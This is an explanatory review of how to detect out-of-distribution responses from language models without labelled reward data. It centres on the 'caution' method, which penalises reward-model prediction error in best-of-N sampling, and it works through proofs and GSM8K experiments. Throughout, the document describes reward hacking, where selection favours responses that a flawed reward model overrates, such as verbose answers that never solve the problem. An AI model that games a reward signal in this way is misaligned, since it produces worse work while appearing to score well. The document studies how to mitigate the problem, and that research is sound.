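# Detecting out-of-distribution responses from language models without labelled reward data

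## What is an out-of-distribution response, and how is a detector of one judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which can confidently label a picture of something outside all their categories. The same problem arises with text that language models generate. In many systems a second network grades that text, and its grades are least reliable on text unlike its own training data.

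A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model, seen this way, a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The network that grades responses is called the reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes how engineers build one from a language model already tuned to follow instructions. They replace the model's last layer, which outputs a number for every entry in the vocabulary, with a layer that outputs a single number, the score.

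The labels come from annotators, who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the annotators' choices as closely as possible. It does not constrain the score of a response that resembles none of those the annotators compared.

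The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality rises with N at first, because more draws give more chances of a good response. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a small Llama model as the policy. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512, although the winning score can only go up as N grows. This is reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises but true quality stays the same or falls. Selecting the highest-scoring response is enough to cause it, without anyone intending it.

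Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and selected responses by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the large model's score for the selected responses rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the curve follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy (a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution), and α and β are fitted to the data. The curve therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so having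 few labels limits the gain however strong the selection is.

One reason to expect a reward model's errors to be concentrated in unfamiliar responses is that the model must extrapolate to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward hacking as a distribution shift, in which optimization queries the reward model in regions that the preference data barely constrain. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise warns that scores become miscalibrated, or easier to exploit, as responses become less like the reward model's training data.

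Another reason is that an average can hide rare, large errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's quality by its squared error averaged over the policy's responses. Suppose one kind of response turns up once in a thousand draws and the reward model overrates it by a full point. This adds only 0.001 to the average. But a batch of 512 draws contains at least one such response about 40% of the time, and best-of-N returns that response if its inflated score is the highest in the batch. Accordingly, their bound on the loss from best-of-N includes a term √(N·ε²), where ε² is the average squared error, and they construct cases where the loss grows about that fast.

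Noise can also inflate the scores of familiar responses. Gao and colleagues analyse the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 above average is expected to be only 1 above average in quality, and the rest is noise. Selecting for high scores then yields responses that are worse than their scores indicate, but stronger selection never lowers true quality. They therefore infer from the observed fall in quality that worse-behaved noise or some other mechanism is also involved. A detector of unusual responses cannot correct for noise in the scores of ordinary ones.

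### Out of distribution from what?

Whether a response is out-of-distribution depends on which distribution it is compared with. There are at least three options: the policy's ordinary responses, the reward model's training data, and the responses that suit the particular prompt.

Relative to the policy, "out of distribution" can only mean a rare draw, because every best-of-N candidate is drawn from the policy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish outliers from distribution shift, since an outlier may come from a low-probability region of the same distribution. A draw is unusual if it has some feature that most draws lack, such as being in another language or missing a final answer. A low total probability isn't enough to make it unusual. For example, a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with probability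 0.9, is about as ordinary as any the policy produces, but its total probability is below one in a billion.

The thing that does change with N is the distribution of winners. For best-of-N the KL divergence from the policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is zero at N = 1 and about 5.2 at N = 512. Selection can bring rare draws to the top while the sampling stays exactly as it was. (There is one way for a real shift to get in. If someone fits a detector to responses on school arithmetic and then applies it to logic puzzles, the new responses do come from a different distribution than the reference set.)

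The case for detection is that a reward model's scores are unconstrained away from its training data, so those data are the right reference for a detector. They are often unavailable; LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that developers do not always release them. Yu and colleagues use "OOD" both for responses atypical of the policy and for responses outside the reward model's training distribution, and they use samples from the policy to approximate that distribution. This works well if the annotators compared responses from the same policy. The approximation cannot have been exact in Yu and colleagues' main experiments, because the OpenAssistant reward model dates from 2023 and the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 2024. A response could be typical of the policy but unlike the reward model's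 training data, and a detector fitted to the policy's samples would not flag it.

Whether a response is out of distribution also depends on its prompt. A solution to a problem about hamsters is out of place under a problem about laundry, however familiar it looks on its own, and a detector that uses only the response will miss the mismatch. LeVine and colleagues account for the prompt by shifting prompts and responses separately, translating one and leaving the other in English. The reward model lost more accuracy from translated responses than from translated prompts. On a hard enough prompt, the policy's ordinary response may itself be unsuitable because the policy can't solve the problem.

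### Unusual, wrong and misscored

A response that is unusual for the policy may still be correct, and we can't tell from its unusualness or its correctness whether the reward model has given it a bad score. In this invented example, the prompt is "Tickets cost 12 dollars each. What do 5 cost? Put the number alone on the last line." The five responses below each have an uncertainty score, where higher means less like the reference set.

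| | Response | Unusual for the policy? | Wrong? | Reward model's score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Excellent question! Let us examine ticket pricing in seven stages…" (never reaches a number) | yes | yes | too high | 0.9 |
| B | "5 × 12 = 60, so they cost 60 dollars. 60" | no | no | about right | 0.3 |
| C | "A gross is 144. Take away seven dozen, 84. 60" | yes | no | too low | 0.4 |
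| D | "5 × 12 = 50, so they cost 50 dollars. 50" | no | yes | too high | 0.1 |
| E | "60" | no | no | too low | 0.7 |

Response A is what people usually mean by reward hacking, and a detector of unusual responses can help with it. The detector can't help with D, which makes a common mistake in the standard layout. The method also has a drawback, shown by C, because penalizing unusual responses lowers the score of a correct one even further. Gibberish would also be unusual and wrong, but if the reward model already gives it a low score, flagging it doesn't help best-of-N.

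Yu and colleagues give real examples of a reward model misranking responses. For a problem about laundry, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was a neat step-by-step solution that halved the wrong person's laundry and got the wrong answer. For a problem about a pet shop, the reward model ranked a correct, properly formatted response 976th out of 1,000. They then applied caution, their method of lowering the reward where a small network fails to predict the reward model's internal features. The laundry response fell to 996th and the pet-shop response rose to 1st. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the correction improves the ranking.

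### Direct tests

The direct way to judge a detector is to test whether its scores separate responses already sorted into two groups. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of positive cases scoring above a threshold) against the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases scoring above it) for every possible threshold. The area is easier to interpret as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

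With five scores one can do it by hand. Count "unusual" as positive, so the positives are A and C and the negatives are B, D and E, which makes six pairs. A's 0.9 beats all three negatives. C's 0.4 beats B's 0.3 and D's 0.1 but loses to E's 0.7. That is five wins out of six, an AUROC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

The AUROC changes with the definition of a positive, even when the scores stay the same. If "wrong" is positive, the positives are A and D. A still scores above all three negatives, but D, at 0.1, scores below all three, so the AUROC is 0.5. If "misscored" is positive, everything except B is positive, three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75. The same five scores are therefore decent at detecting unusual responses but useless for detecting wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows this in formulas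 for the AUROC for outliers and the AUROC for misclassified inputs, which differ only in the label.

In practice, too, a score can be good at detecting a model's mistakes but poor at detecting text from a different source. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the probability a classifier gives its top answer for both tasks. On a network trained to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, this score separated wrong tags from right ones with an AUROC of 96%, but it separated weblog text from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 61%. They note that the weblogs were unusually close to newspaper prose.

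AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone using a detector has to pick one, so papers also report the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, most often 95%. To catch both A and C in the table, the threshold has to drop to 0.4, where it also catches E, one of the three in-distribution responses, so the false-positive rate is one in three. Unlike AUROC, this rate depends on which class a paper calls positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts the OOD samples as positive, as in this calculation, whereas *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts the in-distribution ones. Under the 2017 convention, one sets the threshold so that B, D and E are all accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of OOD responses accepted with them. C is accepted and A is not, so the rate is one in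 two.

LeVine and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection directly on a reward model. They made the foreign-language responses by translation, so they knew which responses were out of distribution without anyone judging quality. A score computed from the reward model's outputs detected foreign-language responses to English prompts with an AUROC of about 73%, but its false-positive rate was about 71% at a 95% true-positive rate. A detector with a respectable-sounding AUROC can therefore still have a false-positive rate too high for practical use.

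When reward hacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the hacks a detector catches, and AUROC does not reflect this. If 5 of the 512 responses in a batch are reward hacks, a detector that catches all 5 at a false-positive rate of 10% also flags about 51 of the other 507, or roughly ten false alarms for each hack.

### Indirect tests and the role of labels

An indirect test checks whether the uncertainty score improves best-of-N selection, without sorting responses into usual and unusual. Researchers subtract the score, times some weight, from the reward, run best-of-N on the result, and check whether accuracy improves or at least stops falling at large N. Yu and colleagues tested caution this way. This test is the closest to how people want to use a detector, but it is weak evidence that the score detects unusual responses as such, because the score might instead be tracking correctness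 or just formatting. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and that selecting by their uncertainty score alone at least filters those out. Nor does a lack of improvement show that the score fails to detect unusual responses, since even a perfect detector would bring no gain if the misscored responses that win were all like D.

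"Without labelled reward data" means that the detector is not fitted to preferences between responses or to correctness labels. It can still use prompts, unlabelled samples from the policy, and an existing reward model. Allowing the reward model is generous, because it was itself trained on labels. A method like caution, which builds on the reward model's internal features, avoids the need for new labels but still depends on those earlier ones. Labels can also influence the detector through the choice of settings. Yu and colleagues compared six weights for their penalty by accuracy on GSM8K, and keeping the best weight from such a comparison means using an answer key to tune the method. Using the key only to mark the responses that best-of-N finally selects is consistent with the restriction, because those marks are not used to build or tune the detector.

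## How can a detector be trained on a model's own unlabelled responses?

Without labels, a detector can learn what ordinary responses look like but not which of them are good. For example, a network can be trained on ordinary responses to do a task whose correct answers can be generated automatically. Its error on a new response is then used as the uncertainty score. The error should be small for responses like those in the training data and larger for others.

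### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) comes from work on video games. A program that learns by trial and error needs a reason to try new things when points are scarce, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where they can be hundreds of steps apart. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded such a program for reaching unfamiliar screens, measuring unfamiliarity with two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns a screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network f̂ trains on the screens the program has already reached, using gradient descent to lower the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The squared error on a new screen is the program's novelty bonus.

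The target's outputs have no meaning, but errors in predicting them have fewer causes besides novelty than errors in predicting the next screen. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the quantity to be predicted, a predictor without the information or capacity to match it, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is novelty. Predicting the next screen brings in randomness, because a television showing static stays unpredictable however often the program has seen it, and a program rewarded for its own errors would keep watching it. A fixed network avoids this randomness because it always gives the same output for the same input. Choosing a predictor whose architecture could reproduce the target deals with the lack of capacity, but imperfect training can still cause errors.

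"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Predictors were trained on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, with the total held constant, and tested on new images of that other digit. Their error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose. RND can therefore measure how familiar an input is, as well as separate seen from unseen kinds of input.

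RND would detect nothing if training made the predictor match the target network exactly, because its error would then be zero on every input, familiar or not. Burda and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent did not find this perfect predictor in the digit experiment, but that result doesn't guarantee the same for other networks or for text.

### Turning the bonus into a penalty

Subtracting a novelty bonus, instead of adding it, turns it into a penalty for unfamiliar actions. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. It has to estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded, and some of those estimates will be far too high. Because it picks the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to choose overestimated ones, as best-of-N does with a faulty reward model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as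 Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) proposed subtracting a novelty bonus from the estimated values, so that the program stays close to what the recordings cover.

RND was the natural choice of bonus, but it performed poorly in their experiments. On recordings of a simulated walking robot, the RND error was much the same for recorded actions as for random actions, actions shuffled between situations, and recorded actions with added noise. An autoencoder, which compresses an input and then reconstructs it, separated the recorded actions from most of the others, so they used its reconstruction error instead. They tentatively suggested that RND had worked well on images, where even a random convolutional network extracts meaningful features, and that this doesn't carry over easily to a robot's continuous movements.

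Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on the same recordings and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that is too small may fail to match the target even on its training data, so its error would be high everywhere. They can't be sure this explains the earlier result, because the earlier paper doesn't list the RND settings behind its published results. They also cite earlier work in supervised learning, where fitting random networks gave uncertainty estimates competitive with those of ensembles.

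Still, when Nikulin and colleagues used this RND error as a penalty, their program did badly. The actor, the network that chooses actions, learns by following the gradient of estimated value minus penalty, and they suspected that this gradient did not lead to actions with a low penalty. To check, they removed the value estimates and trained the actor on the penalty alone, apart from a term that keeps its choices varied. With most designs of the target network, the penalty still stayed well above its level on recorded actions. The exception was a design in which the robot's situation rescales and shifts the features computed from the action. With this target, their method averaged 85.2 on 18 standard datasets, equal to an ensemble method that needs up to 50 networks and well above the 73.6 of the best other method without an ensemble.

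The dispute was over whether the error separates familiar from unfamiliar actions and whether a network can learn to avoid the penalty. The size of the predictor most likely explains the conflicting results on the first question, and the answer to the second depended on the design of the target. Neither experiment is a close match for language models. Random and noisy actions are crude anomalies, whereas every candidate in best-of-N comes from the policy whose ordinary responses the detector has to learn. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) also criticises the bonus in its original use, attributing to RND a "bonus inconsistency" that hinders deep exploration.

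### Caution step by step

Best-of-N scores finished responses and has no actor to train. A penalty only has to improve their ranking, so the difficulty that Nikulin and colleagues solved does not arise. Yu and colleagues' method, caution, adapts RND to this setting with one large change. Its target is part of the reward model instead of a random network.

1. Collect training prompts and sample responses to them from the policy. Yu and colleagues use at most 5,000 examples from the training split of GSM8K, and their diagram of the method shows one response per prompt.
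2. Feed each prompt x and response y to the reward model, with its weights frozen, and record the activations at layer L. These are the features T(x, y). The main experiments use L = 10.
3. Train a separate network P to produce the same features from the same text, by minimising the average of ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. For a new response, compute the uncertainty score α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
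5. Give each of the N candidates the penalised reward r̂(x, y) − λα(x, y), where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty, and keep the candidate with the highest.

Suppose layer L has only three activations. If the reward model produces (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) and the predictor produces (0.9, −0.4, 1.8), then α = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. On a more unusual response, they might produce (0.2, 1.5, −1.0) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), giving α = 0.36 + 1.44 + 2.56 = 4.36. Both networks take the prompt and the response as input, so a familiar-looking solution to the wrong problem can in principle also produce a large error.

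Rewards and prediction errors come on unrelated scales. Yu and colleagues therefore shift and rescale each of them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a separate set of responses. In their experiments, however, λ doesn't mean quite what it means in step 5. They describe λ = 1 as selection by the uncertainty score alone, whereas r̂ − α would still give the reward as much weight as the penalty. Their description fits a weighted average, (1 − w)r̂ − wα, and on that reading their setting of 0.8 ranks responses as λ = 4 would in the formula. (Their appendix gives 0.8 in its table of settings but 0.2 in the accompanying text.)

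Changing the target brings back a source of error that RND had removed, which is that the predictor may be unable to match its target. Burda and colleagues could choose a predictor able to reproduce the target exactly. Yu and colleagues mostly use a predictor built from simpler blocks than the reward model's, and it may be unable to reproduce some features however many examples it trains on. Part of α may therefore reflect how hard a response's features are to copy, and they can be hard to copy even when the response is not unusual.

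A predictor can also copy T too well, because detection depends on the gap between its errors on ordinary and unusual responses. A predictor with errors of 0.25 and 0.60 on the two kinds can separate them, but one with errors of 0.12 and 0.13 barely can, even though it copies T more accurately. In the limit where P equals T, α is zero for every response, and selection uses only the plain reward again.

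Yu and colleagues report evidence of this from six predictors. Two had the same kind of blocks as the reward model, and their training loss reached 0.127. The other four kept the reward model's width and depth but used simpler blocks, and their losses were between 0.242 and 0.281. Despite their higher losses, the simpler predictors gave higher accuracy in best-of-N at the largest N, at 81.3% to 82.2%, compared with 80.2% and 78.4% for the other two. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two predictors with the reward model's kind of blocks had learned to reconstruct the features of unusual responses too.

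That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Among the four simpler predictors, the one with the lowest loss had the highest final accuracy, so a worse fit did not bring better selection. The two groups also differ in architecture, so something other than the quality of the copy may be responsible. And each predictor has only one reported loss, but testing the explanation requires separate losses on usual and unusual responses.

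This finding seems to conflict with the lesson from offline reinforcement learning, where the suspected fault was a predictor that was too small. But Nikulin and colleagues also avoided making the predictor larger than the target, because a larger one sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs too. A workable predictor falls somewhere between one that can't fit ordinary inputs and one that fits everything, and this range depends on the target and the data. Without labels or known anomalies, a developer has no direct way to find it. Training loss alone isn't enough, because a lower loss can mean either a better detector or a worse one.

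### A two-dimensional example

A linear example shows where the error comes from. Suppose two numbers describe each response, a and b, where a might be the soundness of the solution and b the showiness of its style. The true reward is a, but the reward model has learned a + 2b. The two agree when b = 0, as in the reward model's training data, which has no showy responses. On a showy response, the reward model's score is too high by 2b.

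In a linear example, the target is 0.7a − 0.4b, the student (the predictor) starts at 0.1a + 0.6b, and the training responses all lie on the line b = 0. For each training response, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the student's weight on b is twice the student's error times b, which is zero. Training therefore moves the weight on a from 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the weight on b at 0.6. The trained student, 0.7a + 0.6b, differs from the target by b, so its absolute error is |b|, which is zero on the training line and grows with distance from it.

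Now let α = |b| and λ = 2.

| Response (a, b) | True reward | Learned reward | α | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Of (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), the worse response has the higher learned reward and the better one has the higher penalised reward. Any λ above 1.5 reverses the learned reward's ranking. The response (1.5, −0.5) has the highest true reward of the three, but the reward model underrates it and the penalty lowers its score further. This happens because the student's error has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the reward model overrates or underrates a response.

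The example uses the absolute error, as the paper's main theorem does, but the method itself uses the squared error, which penalises small departures from the training line too little. A response (0.8, 0.5) has a learned reward of 1.8. A penalty of 2|b| reduces this to its true reward of 0.8, but a penalty of 2b² subtracts only 0.5 and leaves 1.3, which is higher than the score of (1, 0). The excess over the true reward is limited, because 2b − λb² is never more than 1/λ, which is 0.5 when λ = 2.

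### What the theory proves

Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this example, which they present as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language. They fix one prompt and represent each response as a vector y with d coordinates. The true and learned rewards are both linear in y and agree on a subspace V of dimension k, much smaller than d. The true reward depends only on the part of y that lies in V. In the example, V is the line b = 0. The policy's responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

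Selecting by true reward gives the best possible result. If s is the standard deviation of the true reward, the best of N responses has an expected true reward of s·M_N, where M_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. M_N is about 3.04 at N = 512 and is always at most √(2 log N). Best-of-N with the learned reward loses a fixed share of this. If the spurious part of the learned reward has standard deviation ρs, the expected loss is

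(1 − 1/√(1 + ρ²)) · s · M_N.

If a and b in the example are independent standard normals, then s = 1 and ρ = 2, so best-of-N gets 1/√5, or about 45%, of the attainable reward. At N = 512, it gets 1.36 out of 3.04, a loss of 1.68, and the loss grows with N.

For penalised selection, suppose that α(y) roughly equals the length of the part of y outside V, and that λ is large enough for the penalty to cancel the worst possible overestimate. Then the penalised reward exceeds the true reward by at most a small error term. The selected response has a penalised reward at least as high as that of the truly best response, so its true reward is also at least that high, up to the error term. In this model, the best true reward is independent of the part of a response outside V. The truly best response therefore has an ordinary amount of b on average, and its expected penalty is λ times the average length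 of that part. This gives a bound on the expected loss that does not depend on N.

The bound in the example is 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.60, for every N. That is only slightly better than best-of-N's actual loss of 1.68 at N = 512, and worse than its actual loss for small N. But the bound is loose. When b ≥ 0, the penalised reward with λ = 2 is exactly a, so the selected response is at least as good as the truly best of the roughly 256 candidates with b ≥ 0, and the actual loss is at most about 0.2. As N grows, the attainable reward grows without limit while the loss stays bounded, so the share of that reward that the penalised choice achieves tends to 1.

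These proofs assume, without saying so, that the parts of a response inside and outside V are uncorrelated, which the main theorem's stated conditions do not guarantee. A more basic limitation is that the theorem proves a penalty can recover lost reward but doesn't reproduce the rise and fall in accuracy that caution is meant to prevent. In this model, best-of-N's expected true reward is s·M_N/√(1 + ρ²), which is below the best possible result but always rises with N. The learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the case in which Gao and colleagues had found that stronger selection does no harm.

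For linear networks with enough outputs, a trained student's error on a response is roughly proportional to the response's distance from V. Let the target and the student each produce m numbers from random weights. Training on data that span V makes the student match the target inside V but leaves its weights outside V at their random starting values, as in the example. The error on a response is then the length of (W₀ − W*)u, where u is the part of the response outside V, W₀ holds the student's starting weights and W* holds the target's. A random matrix with enough rows nearly preserves relative lengths, so this error is close to a constant times the length of u. With m = 1, as in the example, the constant depends heavily on the random weights. If the student's weight on b had started near −0.4, the student would have flagged almost nothing. A larger m makes such an outcome less likely because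 the error combines more random weights.

Yu and colleagues state a bound that holds for every possible response at once and requires m to be large compared with k. This can't be right, because the matrix acts on the part of a response outside V, which has d − k dimensions. If d = 1,000, k = 10 and m = 500, the matrix maps 990 dimensions to 500, so there are at least 490 dimensions of responses outside V on which the student makes no error. A bound that covers every response needs m to be large compared with d − k. The mistake matters less for best-of-N, which needs accurate errors only on N particular candidates. By a standard property of random projections, an m that is large compared with log N is enough for that. Yu and colleagues also prove a similar result for two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained.

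### Where the method departs from the proof

The proof requires the student's training data to lie entirely in V, but the method trains the student on samples from the policy, which in the paper's own model can fill the whole space. Training on such samples makes the detector fail. In the two-dimensional example, a single response off the line is enough. Suppose the student also trains on (0.5, 1). The derivative for the weight on b is no longer zero, and training to convergence moves that weight from 0.6 to the target's −0.4. The student then matches the target exactly, α is zero everywhere, and selection goes back to choosing (0.5, 1).

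The argument would still fail if the policy's responses all lay in V, because best-of-N draws its candidates from the same policy. Every candidate would then have b = 0, so the learned reward would be right about all of them and there would be nothing to detect. The theorem requires training data from one distribution and candidates from another. It would apply to a student trained on the reward model's own training data, if those data lay in V and the policy's responses did not, but it doesn't cover replacing those data with policy samples.

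The method can still detect unusual responses, for reasons outside the proof. One is that training stops before convergence. Suppose b is 0 in 99 responses out of 100 and 1 in the other, while a varies in all of them with variance 1. Under gradient descent with small steps, the student's error in the weight on b shrinks a hundred times more slowly than its error in the weight on a. When the error in a has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in b has fallen by less than 5%. A student stopped at that point flags the rare feature strongly, but after a hundred times as much training it would flag almost nothing. Yu and colleagues train for five passes over the data at a low learning rate. If this explanation is right, those settings are part of why the detector works. The useful signal would then come partly from imperfect training, which Burda and colleagues had listed among the causes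 of error other than novelty.

Another reason is that the training sample is finite. A kind of response that turns up once in 10,000 draws has about a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 training responses. Best-of-512 on a hundred problems draws 51,200 responses, about five of which will be of that kind. If the kind is absent from training, a student with many more parameters than the linear one could have large errors on those responses even after long training. This doesn't help with a kind of response that turns up once in a hundred draws, since the training sample will contain about fifty examples.

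The proof also assumes a random target, while caution uses the reward model's features. This difference matters because Yu and colleagues also tried random targets and found them much less effective. They take this as evidence that the target must carry meaning relevant to the task, and Rezaeifar and colleagues had suspected something similar about random features. Yu and colleagues still see their results as supporting prediction error in the earlier dispute, arguing that it works when it uses pre-trained features.

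Judging by the linear model, such features could help by giving more weight to the directions in which an unfamiliar response can most easily distort the reward. If the random target is replaced with a fixed matrix R that stands for the reward model's features, and the student keeps its random start, the expected squared error for a response whose part outside V is u becomes ‖u‖² + ‖Ru‖². The first term comes from the student's random starting weights and weights all directions equally. The second is large in directions to which the reward model's features respond strongly, and these are the directions that can most easily distort the reward because the later layers compute it from those features. A random target responds about equally in every direction, so it gives them no extra weight.

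The same calculation shows why the student's starting point matters. The first term exists only because the student starts from random weights unrelated to the target's. A student that started as an exact copy of R would have no error on any input, before or after training. Some of Yu and colleagues' predictors share the reward model's token embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, and so start as partial copies of it. Yu and colleagues suspect that this sharing weakens detection, but their results are mixed. Among the simpler predictors, the one with its own embeddings reached the highest peak accuracy, 82.7%, while one that shared the reward model's embeddings and kept training them had the highest accuracy at the largest N.

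## Does prediction error pick out bad responses on familiar prompts?

The proof for caution does not cover the way its predictor is trained, so the case for the method rests on experiments. In the main experiment, which kept the prompts familiar, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's responses to up to 5,000 training problems from GSM8K. They then ran best-of-N on GSM8K's test problems, doubling N from 1 to 512. The reward model was a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant. The prompt told the policy to work step by step and end with the answer in the form "#### 45". They capped responses at 500 tokens and repeated the sampling three times to calculate 95% confidence intervals.

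| Selection by | Best accuracy at any N (%) | Accuracy at N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 ± 1.2 | 71.5 ± 0.3 |
| Uncertainty score alone | 81.3 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 0.3 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 ± 0.6 | 81.1 ± 0.1 |

At N = 512, caution is 9.6 points above the reward model alone, and the uncertainty score alone, which ignores the reward, is 8.8 points above it. Adding the reward to the uncertainty score gains 0.8 points at N = 512 and 1.3 at the peak. On these problems, most of the improvement therefore comes from replacing the reward with the uncertainty score rather than from correcting the reward.

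Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy, both relative. The 15.5% compares caution's accuracy at its best N with the reward model's at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the relative gain is 13.4%. Caution's accuracy falls 1.5 points from its peak, and the confidence intervals at the two points don't overlap, although Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improves monotonically with N.

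The comparison at N = 512 is also kind to caution, because nobody who knew where the reward model peaks would draw 512 responses and trust it. Stopping at the best single N gives 79.3%, and caution at N = 512 beats that by 1.8 points. Finding the stopping point may not need labels either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right and wrong responses have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Accuracy rises and then falls if the right responses have the higher mean and the wrong ones the larger spread. With few draws the means matter most, and with many draws the spreads do. The two maxima meet at roughly

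n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1 for right responses and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. Reducing the 1.3 to 1.15 raises n* to more than four billion. So a penalty that mostly lowers the scores of the top-scoring wrong responses can make the fall disappear, whether or not those responses are unusual.

Yano and colleagues choose when to stop by fitting two normal curves to a problem's unlabelled scores, treating the curve with the higher mean as the right responses, and computing n* from the fit. This assumption can be wrong, most obviously on problems where the reward model scores wrong answers higher. Still, the method takes little compute and trains no predictor, and because it adapts to each problem, it could in principle do better than any single N. It has not been compared directly with caution.

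### Varying the weight, the target and the depth

Yu and colleagues varied the weight on the uncertainty score from 0 (reward only) to 1 (uncertainty only), both for caution and for RND with a random target.

| Weight on the uncertainty score | N = 512: caution (%) | N = 512: random target (%) | Best at any N: caution (%) | Best at any N: random target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
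| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| 1.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |

The main results match the row for 0.8, so they were produced with that weight, although the paper also gives 0.2. At 0.2, caution would have prevented very little of the fall in accuracy. Accuracy at N = 512 stays within 1.2 points across the upper half of the range, but drops by more than four points when the weight goes from 0.6 to 0.4. A developer without an answer key could set the weight to 1 and lose about a point, at least on GSM8K.

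The random target did far worse than the reward model's features, but at a weight of 0.8 it still recovered 3.7 of the 9.8 points that caution recovered. Some of that recovery may have come from weaker selection on the reward, which reduces reward hacking even if the uncertainty score detects nothing. If pure noise replaced the uncertainty score at the same weight, the combined score would have a correlation of only 0.24 with the reward, and best-of-512 would raise the reward about as much as plain best-of-2 or best-of-3 does. Yu and colleagues did not run that noise control.

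The gap between caution and RND fits Yu and colleagues' view that the target has to carry meaning relevant to the task. But the design of a random target can also matter, as it did in offline reinforcement learning.

Features from deeper layers seemed to work better. On a smaller test of 100 problems with 100 responses each, accuracy at the largest N was 77% with features from layer 2 and 84% with features from layer 10.

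| Layers in target and predictor | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the largest N (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 77 |
| 4 | 81 | 77 |
| 6 | 83 | 78 |
| 8 | 84 | 81 |
| 10 | 84 | 84 |

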